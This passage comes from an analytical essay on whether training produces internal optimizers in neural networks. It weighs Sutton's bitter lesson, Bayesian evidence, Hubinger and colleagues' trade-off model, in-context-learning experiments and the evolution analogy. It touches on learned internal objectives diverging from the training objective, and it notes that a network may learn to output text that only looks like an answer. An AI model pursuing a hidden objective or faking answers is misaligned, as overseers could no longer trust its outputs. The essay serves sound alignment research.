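None of the historical cases involves a search that training put into a network. Sutton does say that learning "is like search", but he means that both can use massive computation, which doesn't imply that whatever learning produces will search. His computer vision example is evidence against that inference, since those networks succeed without any search at run time.

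His cases do give some support to premise 3. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with its hand-written tree search than without it, so looking ahead helps in Go. If training could produce something similar inside the network, the network would play better, but we can't infer from this result whether training can or will do so. The hand-written search also ran the network many times for each move, while a search inside the network would have to fit into a single forward pass.

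### A discovery that discovers

Sutton's second conclusion, that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, creates a different problem for the argument. Alignment researchers often picture an internal optimizer as having a search procedure, a model of the world and an objective that somebody could in principle write down. This looks very much like the kind of simple account of a mind that Sutton wants researchers to give up. If he is right, a network that has mastered a complex task might contain an enormous tangle of special cases, with no separate search and no single objective.

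The reply is that Sutton thinks the complexity is in what a mind knows, and that a fairly simple procedure can acquire this knowledge. AlphaZero combines a short tree search program with a network that evaluates positions using a huge number of weights that nobody can summarize. An internal optimizer could likewise be a compact search that relies on a very complicated model. Training might also do best to find a method of discovery, if that is the best thing for people to build.

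Flint distinguishes two levels of search. At the outer level, machine learning searches for an AI that works at all. At the inner level, he thinks the finished AI most likely searches for explanations of what its sensors detect and for plans that achieve its goals. Another participant in the discussion argued that an AI can't come up with ideas its makers never had unless it runs something like a search over possible ideas.

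The reply weakens the objection more for the search procedure than for the objective. A short procedure can work with complicated knowledge, but also with a complicated objective. That objective might consist of thousands of conflicting learned preferences, much as AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depends on all its weights. So Sutton's second conclusion is compatible with inner search, but it is a reason not to expect that search to have a single, simple objective.

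The comparison between researchers and training also has a weak point. Sutton's researchers could abandon an approach after ten years and start again with a better one, whereas gradient descent has to get from one solution to another through many small changes, most of which must lower the loss. In this respect it resembles the researchers Sutton criticizes, who take whatever improvement is available now. Special-purpose rules help at once, while a partly formed search algorithm may not help at all. Perhaps the pattern Sutton describes also occurs within a training run, with heuristics improving quickly, reaching a plateau and then giving way to something more general. Branwen expected roughly this of language models. But the network would have to keep improving as it moved from heuristics to search.

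A better reason to expect training to produce some process of discovery is that gradient descent can change the weights only after the network has given its answer. If the task requires working something out on the spot, such as what a new user wants, the network has to do that itself. This argument doesn't depend on any preference for short programs, and it applies to language models as much as to game-playing programs. But it doesn't establish what the process is, because a network can respond to new information by searching or by applying a fixed rule that takes the information as input.

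A player has two slot machines, one of which pays out on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%. Somebody shuffles them before each game, so the player doesn't know which is which. One simple rule is to stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. The first pull wins half the time. From the second pull on, the player is at the better machine 70% of the time and wins 58% of pulls. A network that had learned this rule would improve during every game with its weights fixed, and it would need to store only the last machine played and its result. It would not be comparing plans or looking ahead, though it would look as if it were finding out which machine was better.

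### What success is evidence for

We can express the whole dispute in terms of probabilities. Let O be the hypothesis that training a given architecture on a given task produces an internal optimizer, H the hypothesis that it produces heuristics alone, and S the observation that the network masters the task. Bayes' theorem gives

P(O | S) / P(H | S) = P(O) / P(H) × P(S | O) / P(S | H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of success with an internal optimizer to the probability of success without one.

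Suppose that before seeing any results we give O a probability of 0.3 and H a probability of 0.7. Out of 100 training runs, we would then expect 30 to produce an internal optimizer and 70 to produce heuristics. If 60% of each group master the task, 18 of the successful runs will have an optimizer and 42 won't. The probability of an optimizer given success is therefore 18/60, or 0.3, the same as before. So the success, however impressive, gives us no evidence about whether the network contains an optimizer.

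Now suppose that 60% of the runs with an optimizer succeed but only 20% of the others do. There are still 18 successes with an optimizer, but only 14 without, and 18 out of 32 is about 0.56. Success that is three times likelier under an optimizer has turned a minority view into a slight favourite. Other starting points give different results:

| Probability of an internal optimizer beforehand | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
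|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Any ratio above 1 makes an internal optimizer more probable than before. To conclude that one is more likely than not, someone who starts at a probability of 0.3 needs a ratio above about 2.3, and someone who starts at 0.05 needs one above 19. The ratio can also be below 1. If heuristics are easier to train and succeed twice as often as optimizers, success lowers a probability of 0.3 to about 0.18.

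The GPT-N respondent is in effect saying that the ratio is large, because mastering language without something like search is so hard. Premises 3 and 4 are reasons to think the ratio is also large for complex tasks in general. Critics of the argument think it is often close to 1.

Skeptics have a good case when the task dictates the behaviour. Researchers have trained networks on problems much like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and reported that a learning algorithm had emerged inside. Many readers of the Alignment Forum took this as evidence that internal optimizers were likely. One critic replied that nobody can play such a game well without using earlier results to choose the next action. Any network that succeeded would have to behave this way, whatever algorithm it ran, so its behaviour was almost no evidence that its weights contained a search.

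Flint's essay gives a similar example from astronomy. He imagines people who have machine learning but not Newton's laws, and who train a network to predict the planets' positions. He presumes that an accurate network has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, since this is the most compact way to predict far into the future. A commenter objected that ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky with quite different models. Accurate predictions for planets in the training data would therefore do little to distinguish Newton's laws from a well-fitted table of cycles. Predicting the path of a newly found comet from a few sightings would be much stronger evidence that the network had learned Newton's laws, because the table would have no entry for the comet.

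The same goes for search. Success on problems close to the training examples has a ratio near 1, and success on unfamiliar problems with long solutions should have a higher ratio. It is hard to say how much higher, because a combination of heuristics can approximate a search well, just as a straight line can approximate a curve well over a short distance.

New successes should also not be counted separately unless they are independent once we assume either O or H. If a language model masters ten tasks, each with a ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which would raise a probability of 0.3 to near certainty. But if one large stock of heuristics can handle the first task, it probably helps with the others too, so ten successes may be little more evidence than one.

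The wide definition of search counts every network that adapts to new information as an internal optimizer. Any generally capable network is then one by definition, which leaves the original dispute unsettled. The starting probability is close to 1, and no experiment can raise it much further. With a narrower definition the ratio matters again, and it depends heavily on what a network can draw on to produce good answers without search. A network could do very well by combining expert answers if it was trained on millions of them, but without any it would have to get its good answers some other way.

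## Whether the design and the data already supply the knowledge

Human knowledge can enter a network through its design or through training on expert answers, without the network discovering it. If the designers build in much of what a task requires, premise 1 is false. If the training data contain it, premise 2 is still true in the sense that the ability lies in the weights, but the network may have learned other people's solutions instead of a way to find new ones. In both cases, success is easier to explain without internal search, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

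### What designers still build in

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His first example is convolution, which Sutton had mentioned only as a small exception. A network needs only nine weights to apply the same three-by-three-pixel filter across a 224-by-224-pixel image, but about 450,000 if each position has its own filter. Brooks thinks that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

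Brooks also argues that engineers who stop writing knowledge into a program often just supply it in another way. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach the network the difference, but Brooks considers this "just as much building knowledge in" as writing a stage that corrects for the light. Someone also has to choose a suitable architecture and training regime for most problems.

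Convolution itself turned out to be unnecessary. The Vision Transformer of 2020 cuts an image into patches and lets each patch use information from every other, without assuming that neighbouring pixels matter most. Nottingham points out in *The Bitter Lesson six years on* that it matched or beat the best earlier networks once it was trained on more than 300 million images. Sutton would have predicted this, although Brooks could reply that people had to gather the images.

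Some built-in knowledge is much harder to replace. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which simulates fundamental particles on a grid. Ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless there unless researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested to Nielsen that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. If so, premise 1 should hold better for language than for physics, since nobody can write down comparable symmetries for language.

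Nielsen also complains that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" without specifying whether this means five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also thinks Sutton chose his cases selectively, since nobody trained a network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in factoring whole numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have achieved far more than faster chips.

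In *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, Beren (2020) objects that most advances came from inventing structures that could use more computation. A plain network of the 1990s, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next, could not classify a large collection of photographs however much computation it had. Older recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, did far worse than transformers at predicting language, even with much more computation and data.

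These criticisms weaken Sutton's history more than they weaken premise 1. The case for internal search depends on whether the built-in knowledge already solves the network's task. Nielsen reports that Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features. One of them gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if the pawn might soon leave the file by capturing something, and this was critical in the second game against Kasparov. A feature like that supplies part of the knowledge needed to play chess well. Convolution only ensures that a cat in the left corner is treated the same as a cat in the right one, so the network still has to learn what cats look like. A transformer's attention layers are even less specific and have no built-in knowledge of grammar or mathematics. Beren's examples show that even a "simple architecture" has some structure, but the argument only requires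 that this structure not already contain solutions to the network's task.

### Search added from outside

A frontier system in 2026, however, contains much more than a transformer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point in a 2025 reply to Sutton. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he sees human bias at every stage of a language model's training, from the choice of text to the design of the rewards, and finds no single clean algorithm that one could simply set running in the world.

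Many large models save computation with mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each piece of text to only a few of the layer's alternative blocks of weights. After pretraining, the long phase of predicting text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of answer that earned a reward more likely. Models also write out their reasoning before answering, call other programs as tools, and run inside loops that give them many attempts or divide the work among copies. These additions differ in whether they provide search at run time and in who wrote that search.

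| Addition | What people specify | Where any search happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | The number of blocks and the form of the router | Nowhere, since the router doesn't try blocks out before choosing |
| Reinforcement learning | The problems and the rewards | In training, over answers and weights |
| Written reasoning | Room to write before answering | In the text, if the model has learned to try and compare approaches |
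| Tools | The programs available | Inside the tool, as with a chess engine |
| Outer loop with a checker | The number of attempts and the test | Outside the network |

The last two rows resemble AlphaZero's hand-written tree search. Written reasoning is harder to classify. Silver and Sutton (2025) observe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm by adding text to its own input and reading it back. The designers supply this loop, but training determines whether the model uses it to compare alternatives. If a model writes down one approach to a problem, detects that it fails and starts on another, the network and its notes together carry out a search, using a method found by training. This fits the argument from simple architectures in spirit, even if no single forward pass contains a search.

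An outer loop can hide how little the network does. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a network picks each one correctly 90% of the time, without looking ahead. It completes the whole proof in about one attempt in 200. If a program runs the network a thousand times independently and a checker throws out the failures, the system has a more than 99% chance of finding the proof. An observer who saw only the finished proof might credit the network with a powerful search. But the loop can't make up for poor guesses. If the network is right only half the time at each step, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail.

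### Human text as stored search

The objection about data is more serious, because language models learn from the results of an enormous amount of searching people have already done. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gives an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic involves making the bait, finding the animal and preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work all this out alone, and it took many generations of trial and error. A child can learn the method by copying the elders, without repeating the trials.

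A language model may be in the child's position with medicine, law or programming. Its training text contains the treatments that worked and far fewer of the thousands that didn't, so the model can recommend a good treatment without comparing it with alternatives. A chess network trained on an engine's evaluations is a smaller example. Such a system could be extremely useful and still contain only heuristics, which would fail where the training data contains nothing relevant.

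Sutton comes close to making this objection. When Patel asked whether language models follow the bitter lesson, he said that they clearly use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview about his new company, he called them "both a positive example and a negative example". He said they could scale because they could absorb the whole internet, but the internet is finite and the world is much bigger. He rejects synthetic data as a solution because a program that generates it describes only a small, partly wrong world. His co-founder Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good.

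Sutton also told Patel that language models have no real goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change which words arrive. If that claim held for everything inside the network, it would rule out an internal objective, but his reason concerns only what the training objective rewards. A network trained to predict people who plan could still do some planning of its own.

Silver and Sutton write that AI can learn many abilities to a competent level by imitating people, but that imitation is unlikely to be enough for superhuman ability in many important fields. New theorems, for example, "cannot be captured by existing human data". They recommend agents that generate their own data by acting and observing the results. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting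 with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that intends to use no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. If agents trained this way master open-ended tasks, they will be much better evidence for the argument from simple architectures than language models are, because they will have had no human answers to copy. AlphaGo Zero is already evidence of this kind, though only for Go.

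### Replies in defence of language models

Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, disagrees that imitation and learning from experience are alternatives. He describes predicting the next word as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses and gets a reward based on how well it predicted. More importantly, he thinks imitation makes later learning from experience possible. A model that has to write a working application gets a reward only when it succeeds, and a network with random weights never would. Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which let industry develop far enough to build solar panels. AlphaGo began with human games and was still superhuman, even if AlphaZero later did better without them.

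Karpathy's defence is similar. In his reply, which MarketNews reposted, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from scratch before reinforcement learning. He doesn't think AlphaZero shows that everyone could skip this stage, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. He still believes the bitter lesson, but as an ideal to aim for.

Patel and Karpathy make a good case that language models can be a step towards systems that discover things, but they don't show that the models' present abilities come from discovery. Patel also concedes part of Sutton's point when he says that people build reinforcement learning environments to teach skills they have chosen. What it takes to predict human text matters more here than whether language models count as an instance of the bitter lesson.

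A better reply is that text usually records the result of a search and leaves out the search. A textbook might state that 8,051 is 83 times 97 without listing the divisors the author tried first. A network that has seen this sentence can remember it, but to complete a similar sentence about an unfamiliar number, it has to find the factors somehow. Results recorded in text therefore reduce the need to search on familiar questions but create some pressure to search on unfamiliar ones. The amount of pressure depends on how often such questions come up in training and whether the network can do the work in the time it has. If it can't, it will learn to write something that only looks like an answer.

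Presenting Sutton's side, Patel suggests that a language model trained only on text from 1900 could not come up with relativity. This would be a good test because we know the answer and the text doesn't contain it. Open problems in mathematics provide a similar test without requiring anyone to assemble a training set of text from 1900.

### Theorems that were not in the text

*A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The task is to determine whether some assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that even the best algorithm's exponent must grow in proportion to n. The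 new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than that. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than determining whether any exist. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and a version in the programming language Lean lets a computer check every step.

The refutation of ETH is a hard case for anyone who thinks that language models only reproduce what people have found. The algorithm was not in the training text. 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) notes that hundreds of papers had taken the hypothesis as a starting point. A model that only repeated the field's opinion would therefore have been wrong. The article also reports that Claude found the core algorithm without human intervention, and that OpenAI announced its own refutation at almost the same time.

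Human knowledge may still have contributed to the result. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, and a new algorithm can combine known techniques in a way that nobody had tried. Trying combinations and discarding those that fail is itself a search, so recombination is no argument against search, but the literature may have greatly reduced the space that the search had to cover.

Human guidance played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers to confirm that every step is valid. According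 to Alpöge's account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he had the search begin with an easier version of the problem, then steered it to a setting where he thought two ideas could be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

So a person chose where to look, at least in outline, and a network contributed an idea that he valued. It is hard to say more about what kind of idea it was. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A proof of this size plainly didn't come out of one forward pass, but its length alone doesn't show whether the model planned it or assembled it from many local steps that the checker accepted.

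Claude worked with less direction on an earlier result about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that someone asked Claude to attack the hypothesis itself. Claude failed, but it produced a different new result along the way, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic describes this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, which again suggests recombination. Still, picking out a worthwhile by-product of a failed attempt takes some judgement about what is interesting, and nobody had told Claude which result to look for.

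These cases count against the strong form of the data objection, which holds that a language model can only return solutions people have already found. They also count against the forecast that human data would put new theorems out of reach, though Silver and Sutton were writing about imitation alone, and these models were also trained with reinforcement learning. Sutton could also reply, as he told Patel, that mathematics is "more like standard planning" because the consequences of each operation are known in advance. On the Sequoia podcast he compared it to AlphaGo, where the designers knew how the moves work. Lean likewise determines what follows from each step of a proof. An agent in the physical world would have to learn the consequences of its actions before it could plan with them, and Sutton says that AI has hardly begun to do this.

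The proofs make it very likely that something in the whole system searches, but they are much weaker evidence about which part does. "Without human intervention" rules out hints from a mathematician, but the system could still have written one long chain of reasoning, or made thousands of parallel attempts while a program discarded the failures. In the first case, most of the search would come from training. In the second, a good part of it would come from the people who wrote that program. The network's guesses must be very good in either case, because no realistic number of attempts would produce a long proof from poor guesses.

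DeepMind separated these contributions for AlphaGo Zero by switching off the tree search and measuring how far the rating fell. The equivalent test here would be to give the same model comparably hard problems, first without the outer loop, then also without tools, and finally without letting it write anything before answering. If it still found proofs without the loop and the tools, the search would have to be in its written reasoning or in the network. If it could still name the key idea of a new proof without writing anything first, that would be fairly strong evidence of a search inside the forward pass, or of heuristics good enough to make search unnecessary.

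## Varied tasks and the precedent of evolution

Premise 3 needs a reason why heuristics would fall short, since they might be good enough to make search unnecessary. The main reason Hubinger and colleagues give is variety. Training can determine in advance which actions succeed and leave the network with finished responses, or the network can compute this at run time. For noughts and crosses, training can easily prepare all the responses, because a few simple rules give perfect play. This is much harder when most situations are new, because each response has to suit many situations that never came up in training. A search at run time only has to find an action for the current situation.

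### A model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues turn this idea into a small model. It measures the work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. The environment contains N different instances, and each needs its own policy, meaning its own rule for choosing actions. The network supplies x bits by searching at run time, and it costs training f(x) bits to produce a network that can do this. Training has to divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among all the instances, but the network can devote its whole search to the instance it is facing. Each instance therefore gets

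(P − f(x)) / N + x

One more bit of run-time search adds 1 to this total and subtracts f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the optimization needed to produce the extra bit. The total therefore increases as long as f′(x) is less than N. If f′(x) rises with x, the total is highest where f′(x) = N, so a more varied environment, which has a larger N, justifies more run-time search.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be 10x². Then f′(x) is 20x, and the best x is N/20.

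| Instances (N) | Best x | Cost of the search, f(x) | Total bits per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 600 | 30 | 9,000 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

The totals fall as N rises because the same amount of training has to cover more instances, but they fall faster without search. Search improves the total by only 2.5% with 100 instances, but nearly doubles it with 600. Beyond about 632 instances, x stays at 31.6 because the search uses up the whole training budget.

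P doesn't appear in the condition f′(x) = N, so with ten times as much training on the same 100 instances, the best x is still 5, and the gain of 2.5 bits is now tiny compared with a total of about 1,000. In this model, more training on the same tasks gives no reason to expect more search, unless the earlier budget was too small for the best amount of search. This is awkward for an argument that starts from the bitter lesson, because Sutton's essay is about growing computation, and in this model the tasks have to become more varied too.

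The cost function also makes search look too easy to learn, since it lets training add search a little at a time. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. We can represent this by requiring a fixed 1,000 extra bits for any search. With 100 instances, search would then lower the total from 100 to 92.5, and it would raise the total only with more than 200 instances. Even with this change, we can use the model to find the best x, but not to determine whether gradient descent can reach it.

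It is also unclear how to measure P. A commenter on the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper asked how many times gradient descent halves the space it searches. One suggestion is to calculate this from the fraction of all possible weight settings that would do at least as well as the trained network. But nobody can calculate that fraction for a large network, so we can use the model to study what favours search, but not to predict the number of tasks at which search will appear.

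### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, each instance needs a completely different policy. Suppose instead that the 600 instances fall into 20 groups that each need only one policy. The effective N is then 20, and search adds only half a bit to a total of 500. Another commenter on the paper cited GPT-2 in making this objection, since it did well on many tasks by the same method, predicting text. When tasks have a lot in common, adding more of them can make shared training *more* worthwhile.

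One participant in the discussion invented a game at the other extreme. The player starts with a random string of characters and adds A or B to it on each of ten turns. After each turn, a hash function scrambles the string so thoroughly that the result looks random, and the player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. The player can learn practically nothing about the current game from past ones. Someone who guesses wins about half the time, but someone who can try out ten sequences before playing wins more than 99.9% of the time. Few realistic tasks are like this. In chess, an undefended piece is usually a problem even in positions nobody has seen before, and in English the same grammar applies to every new sentence.

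Hubinger and colleagues also assume that f doesn't depend on N, reasoning that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. A commenter called this "blatantly false", because a practical search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, 3-SAT is hard, but there is a fast method if no condition involves more than two variables. One of the paper's authors conceded that f depends somewhat on the environment, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need.

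The commenter had a good point, because a search also has to predict what each action would lead to. AlphaZero was given the rules of its games. The programs that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft had no perfect simulator, and their developers didn't use AlphaZero's approach. If every instance needed its own model of consequences, f would grow in proportion to N. N would then cancel out of the condition for the best x, and variety would no longer favour search.

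Variety can also help a network learn a general method in fewer training steps. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to work out a hidden rule from examples in the input. Networks trained on a single type of rule made almost no progress for a long time, then improved suddenly. For linear regression, that improvement took 35,600 steps. It took only 1,900 when the network learned five other types of rule at the same time, even though linear regression then made up only a sixth of the training data. Another type of rule depends on two hidden positions in a string. A network trained on it alone failed to learn it in a million steps, but a network trained on it alongside the others took about 2,300.

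Kim and colleagues found that the tasks share some structure, which the network learns faster when it sees several of them. Shared structure can therefore favor heuristics, by letting one cover many tasks, or favor a method that adapts to each task, by making that method easier to learn. The speedup isn't universal, since combining the other tasks with one based on randomly generated automata (simple machines that produce strings) did not shorten the wait before the network learned that task.

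The formula puts no limit on how much searching a network can do at run time, although Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that a limit must exist. If the network could supply no more than 5 bits, search would raise the total for 600 instances from 16.7 to only 21.3. They also observe that developers use vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, which generally favours heuristics.

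Large language models violate all three assumptions. Their tasks overlap heavily, the resources a general method needs depend on the mixture of tasks, and a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Written reasoning loosens the limit on computation but doesn't fix the other two violations. The theoretical model still gives a reason to expect more run-time search as tasks become more varied if nothing else changes, but in real training other things usually change too.

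Text could also favour search because people wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require a process similar to human judgement, and that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse that machinery to optimize. A commenter tested this argument by replacing "optimization" with "photosynthesis", and it fails because a system can reason about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesize. The comparison is a little unfair, because photosynthesis is a chemical process and optimization is a computation. The commenter's other example, arithmetic, is closer because it is also a computation, but the machinery for reasoning about arithmetic may still be quite different from the machinery for adding two numbers.

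### Experiments with more and fewer tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of variety by changing the number of training tasks and keeping the rest of the training the same. Each task was a problem with eight hidden numbers. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs and noisy outputs, and had to predict the next output. The researchers trained it on a fixed collection of problems, from a handful to many thousands, and then tested it on new ones.

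The network has two good strategies. It can store the problems from training and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. This is the best possible strategy on the training problems, but it does badly on others. Or the network can estimate the hidden numbers directly from the examples by ridge regression, a standard formula that works on new problems too.

With few training problems, the network behaved as if it were using the memorizing strategy. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. More training on the same problems moved the network closer to memorizing below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the network solved new problems almost as well as possible, although memorizing would still have given a slightly lower training loss. Larger networks needed more problems to make the switch. Making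 a network bigger without making its tasks more varied can therefore favour memorization, which fits the fact that P does not appear in the condition for the best x.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. However, the general method, ridge regression, computes the answer directly from a formula, whereas the memorizing strategy scores a list of candidates against the evidence, which looks more like a search. So the experiment supports the claim that variety favours general methods, but not the further claim that these methods search.

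Networks don't always keep a general method once they have learned it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that networks trained on a moderate number of problems first generalized and then switched to memorizing. This happened in three kinds of task, including linear regression. They explain it as a trade-off between error and complexity. Memorizing fits the training problems better, but it becomes more complex with each added problem. Early in training, the network has seen too little data for the better fit to outweigh this complexity, but later it has seen enough. The time before the switch increases more than proportionally with the number of training problems.

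Above some number of problems, the network may never return to memorizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that this limit exists and, in one set of experiments, puts it at roughly 7,000. The time before the network returned to memorizing roughly quadrupled each time the gap between the number of problems and that figure halved.

The toy model treats these choices as ways of dividing one budget between search and tuning. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) casts doubt on this. In a small transformer, the parts that memorized and the parts that generalized developed largely independently, and their relative learning speeds determined which strategy dominated. If so, training can develop both, and a network may contain a general method that rarely determines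 its answers.

Networks that act in an environment also stop memorizing when their tasks vary. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes drones that learned to race on a single track and in effect memorized one path. On an unfamiliar track, one drone turned right and crashed because the first turn in training had been to the right. Training that switched between tracks about 3,000 times produced a policy that could fly tracks it had never seen and that completed all four test tracks built for real drones. But the authors think this policy had learned adaptable manoeuvres, and a heuristic would be enough for that, such as a good general rule for approaching the next gate.

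An experiment in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is harder to reconcile with premise 3. It compares Skipper, an agent built to plan, with a model-free agent, which has no built-in planning procedure. Skipper was better at unfamiliar tasks when both had trained on a limited number of tasks. The model-free agent caught up only when it trained on a different task in every episode. According to the toy model, an agent without search should fall furthest behind when tasks are most varied.

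The tasks may have had enough in common for the model-free agent to learn heuristics that covered them all, or its network may have learned to plan internally. The agent's scores fit both explanations, so somebody would have to look inside the network to find out which is right.

We can say with more confidence that a successful agent in varied environments must store certain information. If two mazes contain identical junctions, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that sees only the junction can't do well in both. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a general version of this, in which an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must have different memory contents where the environments look the same. They also prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate how well it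 could do on a range of related goals, someone could use that memory to reconstruct approximately what the agent's actions lead to. An agent with such a memory has much of what it needs to plan, but the theorem doesn't prove that it plans.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could make internal optimizers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general system. Developers have largely chosen general systems. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) describes recent agents that train across many games or environments, and argues that agents should learn a way of updating from experience as well as a fixed policy. If that becomes normal, developers will deliberately train for run-time learning, and finding it inside a network will be less surprising.

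### The precedent of evolution

Evolution is the best-known example of an optimizer that produced another optimizer. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps whatever variations leave more descendants, yet it produced human brains, which can plan. Hubinger and colleagues connect this to their model. Because plants live in a highly varied world and evolution tuned their policies directly, those policies have to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out a response on the spot from what they perceive, and people can find good plans in environments that none of their ancestors encountered.

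In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Evolution shows that a simple selection process can produce planners. It is much weaker evidence that selection produces them by default, since plants and bacteria have been under selection for as long as our own ancestors and have done well without planning.

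Evolution also differs from gradient descent in that it changes a brain only indirectly, through a genome far too small to list the brain's connections, which may favour compact general methods. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, focuses on another difference, how much work is done at each level. He argues against the prediction that something inside an AI will suddenly begin to improve much faster than training can improve it, as human culture improved faster than evolution.

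If a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. In most species, nearly all this learning disappears when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that if only one part in 10,000 survived this way, human knowledge would still grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add to it.

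AI developers have no reason to copy this arrangement, since it wastes almost everything the inner learner discovers. They put most of their computation into one large training run, and its results stay in the weights. Pope mentions model-agnostic meta-learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in an inner learning loop than in the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all the inner computation and got about the same performance.

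Pope's objection is strong against the prediction of a sudden jump, but weaker against the more modest claim that a trained network might contain some search, since a search can take far fewer than a billion steps. It still weakens the precedent of evolution. Natural selection could hardly adjust a person's responses during their lifetime, so their brain had to work out whatever new responses they needed. Gradient descent adjusts the network throughout training, so it can supply many of the responses that a brain has to discover. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a little closer to evolution, because a model may take thousands of steps before a single reward changes its weights.

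Pope also disputes a lesson about goals that people often draw from evolution. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example of an internal objective diverging from the one that selected it. Pope replies that each brain learns from scratch in the world it grows up in, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs on different data than one trained brain moved to a new environment. If he is right, we can learn little from evolution about how a network with fixed weights will behave when its surroundings change.

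### Who designs the learning algorithm

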